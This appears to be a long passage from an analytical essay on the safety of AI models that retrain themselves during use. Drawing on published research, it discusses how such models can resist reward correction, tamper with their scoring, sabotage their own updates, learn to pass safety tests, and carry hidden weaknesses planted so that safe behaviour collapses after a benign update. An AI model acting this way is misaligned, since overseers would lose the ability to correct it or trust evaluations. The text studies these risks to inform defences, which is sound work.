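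The behaviour is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in one sample of traffic, and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from Codex, its coding agent. The assumption that an answer will affect training is usually wrong for a frozen chatbot, at least for the weights it is running on, but it would be correct under TTRL. The OpenAI models learned from outside graders, however, so the results don't show that a vote among the model's own answers would encourage the same behaviour.

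### When a learner steers its own inputs

In a live service, a model's answers may affect what people ask next. A learner could then raise its score by answering better or by leading people to ask easier questions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learners influence their inputs in this second way. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it, and they looked for changes that would make the algorithm respond.

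One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect. With a standard policy gradient method, it almost always did.

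They then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to their learning rates. The rewards stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often cooperated, because the outer loop was copying learners that had by chance set themselves up for a good next round.

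A second test gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the intended prediction was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but made the later prediction easier. Learners under the outer loop often did this, and learners without it almost never did.

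A training method can reveal the incentive without looking further ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, population-based training produced cooperation even when it acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now has probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current score tends to be high. They found the same error in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time because it credited cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had made possible.

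They also simulated a news recommender whose readers became more interested in a topic when shown an article about it, and used the service less when they disliked what they saw. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers built the possibility of such change into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is among real readers.

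As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one. This brought undesired behaviour close to normal levels in the two simple tests, with some exceptions in small populations, but it didn't work well in the recommender.

TTRL's updates use only the current round's reward, and on a fixed benchmark the model's answers can't change the questions. In a live service, answers could affect what people ask next, and a company that compared versions of the model and kept the best would be running a crude outer loop over many rounds. Discarding the weights after each episode would keep a version from benefiting later from its own influence on users, though the company could still select a starting checkpoint or loop settings that led to the same influence.

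Even on a benchmark, TTRL can misassign credit in something like the way Q-learning does, because it can reward an answer that its own earlier updates made more common.

### Which arrows make tampering pay

Causal influence diagrams can show in advance whether a system could gain from such influence. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw arrows between an agent's decisions, its objective and other variables to show what affects what. An agent can have an incentive to control something, such as a user's opinions, only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through that thing to the objective.

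Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to an agent that might interfere with its own reward function. Write *A*<sub>1</sub> for its first action, Θ<sub>2</sub> for the reward function at the next step and *R*<sub>2</sub> for the reward it then receives. Tampering can pay if this chain exists:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

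The first arrow is missing if the agent can't influence the reward function. The second is missing if the agent evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function, even if that function later changes. The incentive can exist only if both arrows are present, and even then it may not.

The paper's worked example is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially gives more reward for rocks. The user will correct the function if the agent visits the user, but the agent can also change it without the user. An ideal reinforcement learner changes the function to make both objects valuable, then collects both.

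An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no motive to inflate its reward, but it can have a motive to resist correction. Suppose the current function rewards collecting rocks, and the user wants to correct it to reward collecting diamonds. If the agent foresees that the correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it accepts the correction and ends up collecting diamonds. Whether an agent resists correction therefore depends on how it plans as well as on its reward.

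In TTRL, the chain from one round to the next runs through the weights and the vote:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow y^*_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

Here θ again stands for the weights and *y*\* for the majority label. Every arrow exists, and an operator can't remove the arrow from the answers to the label without giving up the majority vote. Using an external verifier instead would remove that arrow, provided the model couldn't alter the verifier.

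Plain TTRL does little to train the model to choose round 1 answers for their effect on later rewards, because the update credits those answers only with round 1's reward. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to influence later rewards is present but hidden, and an outer loop that selected for later reward might reveal it. Tampering with the scoring code would require access to it. A model that only writes answers to mathematics problems has no such access, but a coding agent with write access to the machine that runs the loop would.

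Retraining can also add causal links that are easy to miss. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may fail if developers build the user model from past clicks. Those clicks depend partly on how earlier recommendations changed people's opinions, so these changes can still affect the recommender's policy through the user model.

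### Would further training correct a bad goal?

Hubinger has argued that online learning, meaning training that continues during use, changes the risk from a harmful goal very little. At step *n*, a model that has learned online for *n* − 1 steps is just as likely to have the wrong goal as one that was trained for *n* − 1 steps and then released. The main difference is that developers usually try to contain a model during training, whereas a model that learns online is already acting in the world. An update loop might eventually train away a harmful goal acquired before release, but each update comes after the action, too late to help if the damage is irreversible.

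Others in the discussion mostly added to the worry. One suggested that a deceptive model would do what training rewarded until it could edit its own code, and would then delete the part that applied the updates. Another noted that the model could stop the updates by sabotaging its training, without causing any wider catastrophe. A third observed that natural selection never stopped acting on humans, yet they still don't aim to have as many descendants as possible.

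The questioner accepted that a bad goal was equally likely either way, but thought the threat of modification might affect when a model acted on it. Hubinger agreed that online learning could make it harder for a deceptive model to act against its developers, but doubted that delay was good in itself, since early misbehaviour that people could still correct would at least warn them.

Hubinger's argument is convincing for a single irreversible act but weaker for small harms that recur, because later updates can reduce those harms if the reward measures them. Cursor's users can reject a bad edit, and Cursor can train the next version on that rejection. TTRL's reward doesn't measure harm, so its updates would do little to reduce it. The vote would also do little to correct a network that had a goal of its own, because all 64 samples come from the same weights and would probably share that goal.

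## Which arguments for the safety of tool AI still hold?

Some researchers hope to avoid the dangers of AI agents by building tools instead. A tool AI computes answers and displays them, and a person decides what to do next. The case for tools was based on ordinary software, whose code stays the same while people use it, so it may not apply to a model that retrains itself as it works.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the argument in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the risks of advanced AI. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces it. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

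In this account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action *A* would maximize some quantity *P*, given data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool reports it, with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can make a program report *A* instead of carrying it out if the calculation is a separate step, which Karnofsky thought was true of nearly all modern software. The program also has nothing like a want. Google Maps gains nothing when a driver follows its route, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

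Karnofsky allowed for tools that improve themselves through a process that runs for a set number of rounds, then stops and leaves a new tool. In an email exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he sketched a loop that modifies the program's prediction function, calculates the best action, and displays that action if it is good enough or modifies the function again if it isn't. Running TTRL and then displaying an answer is much the same procedure. But Karnofsky doubted that anyone could build such a loop for general intelligence without first understanding what general intelligence is, because the program would need a way to tell improvements from other changes. TTRL uses agreement among the model's answers as a substitute for such a test, and agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

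### Objections from Yudkowsky and Gwern

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), partly on the grounds that people can't check what a very capable tool displays. If it recommends a DNA sequence whose protein is supposed to cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Asking for an explanation doesn't necessarily help, because the full explanation may be too long for a person to follow. A chess program, for example, chooses a move by searching through billions of positions.

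The programmers could require plans that users understand, but then the program would have to model its users and choose its words for their effect on users' beliefs. Yudkowsky thought a harmless-sounding tool became dangerous at this point. For example, a program that scored its plans by how happy people would be might try to persuade them to take drugs. In a follow-up comment, Karnofsky proposed a fixed procedure, with no goal of its own, for printing the plan and answering questions about it. Yudkowsky replied that a planner whose internal concepts are alien to us couldn't explain itself without working out which statements people would understand or misunderstand.

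Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". He thought it possible but unlikely that anyone could build a superhuman one without letting it improve itself. Most of the dispute was therefore about tools that do not change, and Karnofsky's short remarks on self-improvement went largely unanswered.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises a different objection, that tools will lose to agents even if they are safer. Waiting for a person's approval takes time. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system, then no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. People also become worse at checking as they do less of the work themselves.

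Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. An agent can choose which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and what new data to request. It can also restrict itself to answering questions, so in principle the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. That argument assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it doesn't show how large the advantage would be. The commercial prediction has held up better. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents by 2025.

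TTRL only partly fits the claim about intelligence. Gwern writes that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps" and can only give its best guess from the data it already has. TTRL does somewhat better without acting on the outside world, and without choosing its own training settings as SEAL did. But its gains are limited by what the model can already work out. Gwern's example of a larger gain is AlphaGo, which rose from professional to superhuman play by playing against itself. The rules of Go determined who won each game, and TTRL has nothing comparable.

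### Services and predictors

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) preferred to think of AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a task such as translation, and argued that most work on superintelligence had wrongly pictured AI as the mind of a single rational agent. In this model, learning is part of the development process, which gathers data, trains models and delivers products. A translation service can be excellent without any tendency to improve itself, because improving it is a job for the developers and their AI tools. Development as a whole could still speed up enormously.

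An update loop in a live service can remove the separation between development and use. Cursor's retraining of its coding models mostly preserves it, since Cursor tests each new version before release. If a TTRL system answered users between updates, nobody could test the effect of the last update before the next answer. An operator could restore the separation by stopping the updates and testing the result before displaying any answers, but users would have to wait.

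Bengio and colleagues proposed a stricter design called Scientist AI in 2025. They describe agency as having three parts: intelligence, the ability to affect the world (which they call affordances), and goal-directedness. They think removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI system. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, tightly limits the ability to affect the world, and is supposed to have no goals.

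The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine combines their predictions to estimate the probability of an answer. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the estimate reflects both. Each question goes to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions, so the same question should always get the same estimate.

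Training must also have only one best solution. If several answers could score equally well, a hidden agent might choose among them for their effects on the world. TTRL fails this requirement badly. When the model is split between 12 and 15 on a problem, always answering 12 and always answering 15 would both earn the maximum reward. Chance in the early votes is much more likely than a hidden agent to determine which answer wins, but the objective doesn't rule out a hidden agent.

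*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the rules for training more precise. Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning it must never favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions. The paper rules out any loop in which the model's deployed outputs generate its own training updates. Developers may record what happened after a prediction and include it in the data for a later training run, but they can't feed it back into the current one.

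They then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, would cause a specified harm with a probability above a set threshold. In simplified notation,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000. The argument for safety is that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions, and that *C* is small because training never rewards the consequences of a prediction.

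The proof depends on the accuracy of those two estimates, neither of which anyone has measured for a working system. The paper specifies what the method for preparing the training data must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Honest mistakes are a large part of the problem with TTRL, whose most likely failure is to become confident in a wrong answer.

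Any action would come from separate code around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes, as an example, a program that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the chance of harm, and another layer of code blocks the patch if the estimate is too high. Introducing an interview with Bengio, Robert Wiblin writes that the biggest practical objection had been that people want agents. He says Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. The 2026 proof doesn't establish that, because it covers only the predictor and explicitly excludes agents built around it.

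### The case of a mathematics assistant

Suppose an engineering firm uses a mathematics assistant that retrains on its own votes. When an engineer types in a problem, the assistant runs several rounds of TTRL on it, then displays an answer with its working. It can only display answers; it has no internet connection and can't run code. Someone making the argument for tool AI would call it safe because it can't act on the world, its program is fixed and open to inspection, it carries nothing over between tasks, and people choose both its objective and what to do with its answers.

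The update loop gives the assistant no new way to affect the world, since it changes only numbers in the computer's memory. The assistant still influences the world indirectly, because engineers act on its answers. Gwern points out that Google Maps has the same kind of influence, since it can change a city's traffic by sending many drivers down the same road. But the assistant's reward doesn't depend on what the engineers believe or do, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer gets no extra reward. The loop therefore doesn't create the pressure to manage users' beliefs that worried Yudkowsky.

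That would change if the firm added a thumbs-up button and trained on the clicks. Explanations that engineers liked would then earn more reward, including convincing explanations of wrong answers. Users' reactions are better evidence of the work's quality than the model's votes, but they are more dangerous as a reward in this respect.

The assistant's program is no longer fixed, and how much the firm loses as a result depends on how much of the program it could inspect before. A programmer can read how Google Maps scores a route, but nobody can read a language model's weights that way, even when they are frozen. A language model also lacks the separate display that Karnofsky wanted, because one network both works out the answer and writes the explanation, often in the same stretch of text.

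Frozen models can give misleading explanations too, but users can learn from experience how far to trust them. TTRL rewards only the answer, but its updates also change the explanation. In some of the collapsed training runs, the reasoning still looked normal when the final answer was wrong. The code of the update loop does stay fixed and readable. If the firm also saved the weights that produced each answer, someone could later question that exact version of the model.

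The firm operating the model decides whether its updates carry over between tasks. If the firm keeps them, a bridge calculation on Monday can change the answer to a question about pipes on Tuesday, and two engineers who ask the same thing a week apart may get different results. Nothing carries over in the weights if the firm reloads the original ones after each problem. The firm must also decide what counts as a task. A research project might last months, and resetting only at the end would leave plenty of time for errors to build up. Even with a frozen model, an engineer could carry information over by pasting yesterday's answer into today's question.

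People still partly choose the assistant's objective, since the engineer picks the problem and the programmers decided to reward agreement. Google Maps maximizes something close to what the driver asked for, such as a short journey. The engineer, however, asked for a correct answer, and the loop maximizes agreement on an answer that the model itself supplies. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but this loop can go wrong even if the model understands the question perfectly.

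People also decide what to do with the answer. The loop doesn't change that, but it removes some of the evidence they need to decide well. In the earlier example, a wrong answer led the right one by 40% to 30%, so an engineer who saw the original votes would have good reason to check the result. After three rounds of training, nearly all the answers agree, and the engineer no longer has that warning. The firm could easily avoid this loss by showing the original model's votes next to the final answer.

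### Keeping the assistant a tool

Reloading the original weights after each problem is the simplest defence. It protects the next user but not the current one, whose answer comes from the updated model. It also removes most of the benefit of updating, which comes mainly from training on many problems together. With one problem per episode, the firm could get nearly the same answers from a frozen model and a program that counts votes.

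A reset makes more sense when each episode contains enough material to learn from. The assistant could train on a set of related problems, or write variants of the problem for practice, as in TTCS. But a longer and more varied episode also lets the model move further from the one the firm started with.

The operator could also limit how far the updates move the model, using the KL divergence described earlier. Such a limit restricts how much more likely any particular output can become. If the original model produces some output with probability *p* and the updated model produces it with probability *q*, then on that problem

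$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Suppose the limit on divergence is 0.02. An output that originally appeared 1% of the time could then appear at most about 3.6% of the time, but one that originally appeared once in a million attempts could rise to about once in 350. A limit that keeps ordinary answers nearly the same can therefore let rare ones become far more common. It also provides little assurance about problems on which nobody measured the divergence. In practice, He and colleagues found that adjusting the penalty mostly delayed the decline in accuracy.

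An external verifier does more to repair the objective. For problems that can be stated formally, the assistant could write proofs for a proof checker and learn only from those that pass. The reward would then depend on whether the proof is valid, which is much closer to what the engineer wanted. This would also answer part of Yudkowsky's complaint about answers that people can't check, because the engineer wouldn't have to follow the proof. The engineer would still have to check carefully that it proves the right statement, since a valid proof of the wrong one is useless.

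A verifier wouldn't make the program fixed or stop updates from carrying over. The design would still violate the wording of the 2026 rule from Bengio and colleagues, because the assistant's own outputs would generate its training updates. It would conflict less with the rule's purpose, since a proof checker returns the same result whatever people later do with the proof. If the assistant were instead rewarded for bridges that stay up, it couldn't simply give itself the reward, but the reward would depend on events in the world, so training would favour whatever answers brought those events about.

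The most important part of Karnofsky's argument, that the assistant can't carry out its own plans, still holds if the assistant has no access to tools. But someone else can easily give it that ability. Tallinn pointed out in 2011 that a short "master" program could repeatedly query a question-answering system for the next action and then carry it out. Karnofsky largely agreed that this would be easy, but worried more about the people who would use such a system to gain power. A language model connected to a program that runs its suggestions works in much the same way.

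For an updating model, the restriction also has to apply wherever the model's weights are copied. If the firm trained the assistant in isolation for a year and then copied it into a coding agent, the agent would start with everything the isolated model had learned. The machine that runs the update loop needs protection too, because an assistant with write access to it could change how its own outputs are scored.

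### Access without learning

One could object that the danger comes from access to the world and the ability to plan far ahead, not from weight updates. A frozen model with internet access, a memory file and a task lasting several weeks could do far more damage than the mathematics assistant. The three pillars support this view. If an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act before it can escape human control, then an assistant that only displays answers lacks the third, however often its weights change.

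Someone can turn a tool into an agent without updating its weights. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into one by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its suggestions and including the results in the next question.

This reply seems right about the mathematics assistant as described. If a regulator had to choose between restricting the assistant's updates and restricting a frozen agent's internet access, it should restrict the agent's access. Karnofsky's main worry in 2011 was that people would use a powerful tool for bad ends, and that worry is about equally strong whether or not the tool learns.

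But the reply treats learning and access as separate risks, and in practice one can affect the other. A firm decides how much access to give a model partly based on what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and updates can change both after that decision. In experiments by Khattar and colleagues, training on ordinary instructions also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A firm would want to know about a change like that before giving the assistant any access.

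Bengio and colleagues restrict both an AI's goals and its ability to act, because each comes in degrees and either safeguard can fail. The mathematics assistant has only the second safeguard by design. Nobody gave it a goal in the world, but its training was not designed to prevent it from developing one. Its access stays restricted only until someone connects its output to a program that acts on it.

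## What does a safety evaluation made before deployment still show?

A firm considering giving its mathematics assistant internet access would probably start with the developer's safety evaluation. Before release, evaluators gave a checkpoint a large set of questions and tasks and reported how often it complied with harmful requests and how much dangerous work it could do. To apply those results, the firm has to assume that its assistant behaves like the checkpoint, but an assistant that has been retraining itself since the evaluation no longer has the checkpoint's weights.

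### From the tested model to the one in use

The firm's assumption combines two inferences. Evaluators see how the checkpoint responds to some inputs and infer how it would respond to others. They then infer that the deployed model will respond as the checkpoint would.

The first inference is uncertain even for a frozen model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, points out that evaluators often write prompts to provoke failures, so the prompts don't resemble ordinary use very closely. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The second inference used to need no argument, because developers froze the weights and so released the same model that the evaluators had tested.

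An update loop can undermine the second inference by changing the model's dispositions or by making it more capable. TTRL, for example, made small models either more or less willing to refuse harmful requests. It also roughly tripled one model's AIME 2024 score, a gain that a test of the frozen model would have missed. A change in dispositions matters more if the developer was relying on the model to refuse to help with an attack, while a gain in capability matters more if the developer was relying on the model being unable to help much anyway.

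Evaluators could anticipate some of the capability gain without running the loop. TTRL has mostly improved models on problems they could already solve some of the time. An evaluator would therefore find much of the skill that TTRL later makes reliable by asking the frozen checkpoint each question 64 times and counting a success if any attempt is right. This test is less useful for a system such as TTT-Discover, which set new records by learning from an outside score.

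How far the original evaluation still applies also depends on whether the operator keeps the weight updates. If the operator reloads the checkpoint after every episode, each episode starts from the weights that the evaluators tested. The evaluators can then test whole episodes with the self-training loop on, instead of single answers. If the operator keeps the updates, each episode starts from different weights, and no fixed set of trial episodes covers them all.

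### Testing the path as well as the starting point

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, proposes that evaluators study how behaviour develops over time in systems that keep learning. It distinguishes frozen systems from three levels of continual learning (CL).

| Level | What changes during use | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Not applicable |
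| CL1, in-context | The text in the context window | Until the session ends |
| CL2, storage-based | Notes or documents outside the model | Across sessions |
| CL3, parameter-based | The weights, or other settings of the system | Across sessions |

TTRL belongs to CL3 if the operator keeps the updates. If the operator resets the weights after every episode, TTRL doesn't fit the scheme neatly, because the weights change only within an episode. A provider's new model releases don't count as continual learning under this definition, although Cursor's retraining every few hours comes close.

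The framework describes a system by its internal state. Write *z*<sub>s,t</sub> for the state after turn *t* of session *s*, including the weights and anything the system has stored. The system draws its output to an input *x* from the distribution

$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

A frozen system's state never changes, so the distribution of its answers to a given question stays the same. In a learning system, each turn's input, output and feedback change the state, so that distribution can change from week to week. Later inputs may also depend on earlier outputs, because users react to what they read and agents choose which tool to use next.

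A state with billions of numbers is too large to evaluate directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead summarize it as a behavioural profile, which covers what the system can do and what it tends to do. They compare this to the way psychologists describe a person by traits rather than by genes and past experiences. The trajectory is how the profile changes over time. The profile leaves out the tools the system has permission to use and particular facts it has picked up, such as a customer's billing record. Evaluators would have to check those separately.

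Ordinary use can move the profile in unexpected directions. When developers rewarded one model for a "nerdy" personality, it also began to mention goblins more often. An attacker could cause such shifts on purpose, for instance with a series of innocent-looking chemistry lessons that gradually make a model refuse less often.

The main tool that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose is a sandbox, a controlled setting in which evaluators let the system learn before anyone relies on it:

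1. Start many copies of the system and take each through a long series of sessions. The inputs can come from a script, from simulated users who react to the answers, or from the system's own choices.
2. Let each copy learn from feedback in its usual way.
3. At regular intervals, pause the learning and run ordinary tests of capability and safety.
4. Resume learning, and record how the results change.

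The records would show which profiles the system can reach and how often it reaches bad ones. Evaluators could also use the records to train a program to predict a deployed system's future profile from its current state and likely next inputs. An operator could then intervene before the system reached a bad profile.

The number of runs limits what a sandbox test can show. Suppose evaluators run 300 independent copies of the model through six simulated months and none goes wrong. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of copies would go wrong under the same conditions. If a service later gave each of a million users a separately learning copy, 1% would be 10,000 copies. The estimate also applies to deployment only if the real users resemble the simulated ones.

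Pacchiardi and colleagues concede two deeper obstacles. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences between two systems grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Even someone who knows the update rule perfectly then cannot forecast beyond a certain horizon. The second is that a system may have several attractors, and sandbox runs that all settle into one provide no information about the others. A single pair of diverging runs demonstrates chaos, and a single run that ends somewhere new demonstrates another attractor, but no number of runs without these signs rules out either.

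TTRL already has several attractors on a small scale, since a model whose votes are split between the answers 12 and 15 can settle on either. Hwang and colleagues predict fairly well which answer a model will settle on, but chance in the votes affects the outcome, so even a good forecaster could give only probabilities.

To make a system easier to evaluate, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers use update rules that shrink the differences between systems, limit how much a system learns between checks, and add circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. Reloading the checkpoint every night is a simple way to limit learning between checks. Plain majority voting increases the differences between systems, since it turns a small lead for one answer into a very large one.

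All this is still a proposal, and the paper reports no sandbox results. It also acknowledges that there may be no way to design a general-purpose learner that avoids both obstacles. Related work offers little evidence either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found few that checked whether a repaired agent stayed repaired once it started learning again.

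### Drift limits and the learner that meets its tests

In a January 2026 post, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested several measures for use after release. Developers could set a measurable limit on how far a model drifts from its tested state and re-evaluate it if it passes that limit. They could log what it learns, or confine learning to one part of the model and leave unchanged the part responsible for safe behaviour. Regulators could replace one-off approval with continuous certification, monitoring the model's behaviour as it changes. The post describes none of these measures as fully developed.

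A drift limit needs a measure of distance. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple one for systems that change often. Let *g*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The drift between one version and the next is

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

If 5 of 1,000 standard requests get a different type of outcome after an update, the drift is 0.5%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so the measurement is mainly useful for finding which requests developers need to inspect.

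In an update loop, each version has to be compared with the checkpoint that the evaluators tested, not only with the previous version. A hundred updates that each change 0.5% of outcomes could together change up to 50% of them, without any single update looking alarming. The drift measure misses TTRL's most likely failure. A model that switches from a correct 15 to an incorrect 12 has answered both times, so its drift is zero. *RADE* recommends scoring the content of answers separately.

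Update logs would give investigators only limited help after an accident. Under TTRL, a model's answers to one problem change mostly because of updates for other problems, so investigators could have a complete log of every problem the assistant trained on and still not know why its answer about a bridge had changed. Confining the learning is difficult for a similar reason. The same weights carry a model's skills and its safety training, and nothing in current designs separates them.

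Continuous testing also exposes the model to its tests. The Oxford post warns that a model may learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe, for instance by becoming more careful whenever questions are formal and systematic. TTRL could also train the model directly on any test question that goes through the update loop. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy of the weights with updates switched off.

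Even with that precaution, test results can still shape the model indirectly. Suppose the operator restores yesterday's weights whenever today's fail a test. The operator then keeps any update that passes, whether it made the model safer everywhere or only on questions that look like tests. This is an outer loop like the one that Krueger and colleagues studied, with test results as the score. The operator could weaken the effect, but not remove it, by changing the questions regularly and keeping some of them secret.

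### Why output tests cannot vouch for an update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, cannot show how the model will behave after its next update, even if it has a perfect record on every possible question.

The theorem concerns a list of forbidden responses, such as working instructions in reply to a question about building a bomb. A model counts as aligned if it never gives a response on the list. It is robustly aligned for a set of training data if it stays aligned after one gradient step of any size on that data. The theorem shows that an aligned model isn't necessarily robustly aligned, and that no black-box test can certify that a model is robustly aligned, even with unlimited questions. Under mild technical conditions, both results hold for any non-empty list and any non-empty set of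 training data, including completely harmless data.

The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce identical outputs. If a layer of a network computes *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*, then for any invertible matrix *A*,

$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)\,x = W_2W_1x$$

The matrix does not change the network's outputs, but it changes the gradient and therefore what the network learns from an example.

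Two networks that no test of their outputs could tell apart can change very differently after the same training step. Suppose each network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The first has weights of 1 and 1, and the second has weights of 100 and 0.01, so both return exactly the number they receive. Each is then trained for one step on a single example with input 1 and target 0.9, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. For an input of 1, the first network's output falls from 1 to about 0.998, while the second's falls from 1 to about −9.

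Bakman and colleagues choose *A* so that the step produces a forbidden response. They also prove that the number of forbidden responses hidden in a network this way can grow in proportion to its spare parameters.

To see whether this could happen in real language models, they trained a hidden weakness into Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Let *G* be a set of good responses, *B* a set of benign training examples and *H* a set of harmful responses. The training minimized

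$$L(\theta;\, G) + L\left(\theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta;\, B);\; H\right)$$

The first term rewards good behaviour under the model's current weights. The second rewards harmful behaviour under the weights the model would have after one training step on the benign examples, 32 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the percentage of Llama's responses to harmful requests from AdvBench that were safe, before and after one training step on different data.

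| Model | Before | After the same Alpaca examples | After Dolly (other instructions) | After GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama with a hidden weakness | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |

Similar training produced one model that answered trivia questions honestly until the update and dishonestly after it, and another that revealed supposedly forgotten private information after the update. The weakness depended on the size of the step as well as on the data. When Bakman and colleagues used a step ten times smaller in both training and testing, they couldn't produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them after it.

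The experiments show that somebody can build such a model, but Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces one. Their ordinary models mostly stayed as safe as before. The largest exception at the main step size was Mistral, whose safe responses to AdvBench fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after one training step on mathematics problems. TTRL takes many steps, so small changes like this might matter more in an update loop than a deliberately hidden weakness would.

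The theorem covers only evaluators who are limited to asking the model questions. An evaluator with a copy of the weights can also apply an update and test the result, as a trajectory sandbox does. The evaluator then learns about the updates the sandbox tried, but has no guarantee about the others.

### Updates that come with a guarantee

A guarantee for every permitted update is possible if the developer examines the weights and restricts how far they can move. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region *T* around the current weights in which every setting meets a chosen requirement:

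$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta', x, y)\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

Here φ scores a failure, such as a wrong classification, and δ is the highest acceptable average. In the simplest version, the region is a separate range for each weight. If a weight of 0.30 may vary between 0.28 and 0.35 and an update would raise it to 0.40, the program sets it to 0.35. The guarantee then holds for any learning algorithm and any training data, including data an attacker has chosen.

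To certify a region, the program calculates the worst output that any weights inside it could produce on each of a set of test examples. It also has to allow for the limited number of examples. For a failure rate, the allowance at 95% confidence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 examples, this margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so a developer who wants to guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% must find a region where the worst-case rate on the examples is at most about 1.1%.

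The guarantee covers only the requirement the developer wrote down, and only on average over inputs like the test examples, so it doesn't rule out a harmful behaviour that nobody specified or a rare failure that barely affects the average. With TTRL, a developer might be able to protect a model's refusals on a known range of harmful requests. Protecting its accuracy on new problems would be harder, because the test examples need correct answers and TTRL is meant for problems without known answers.

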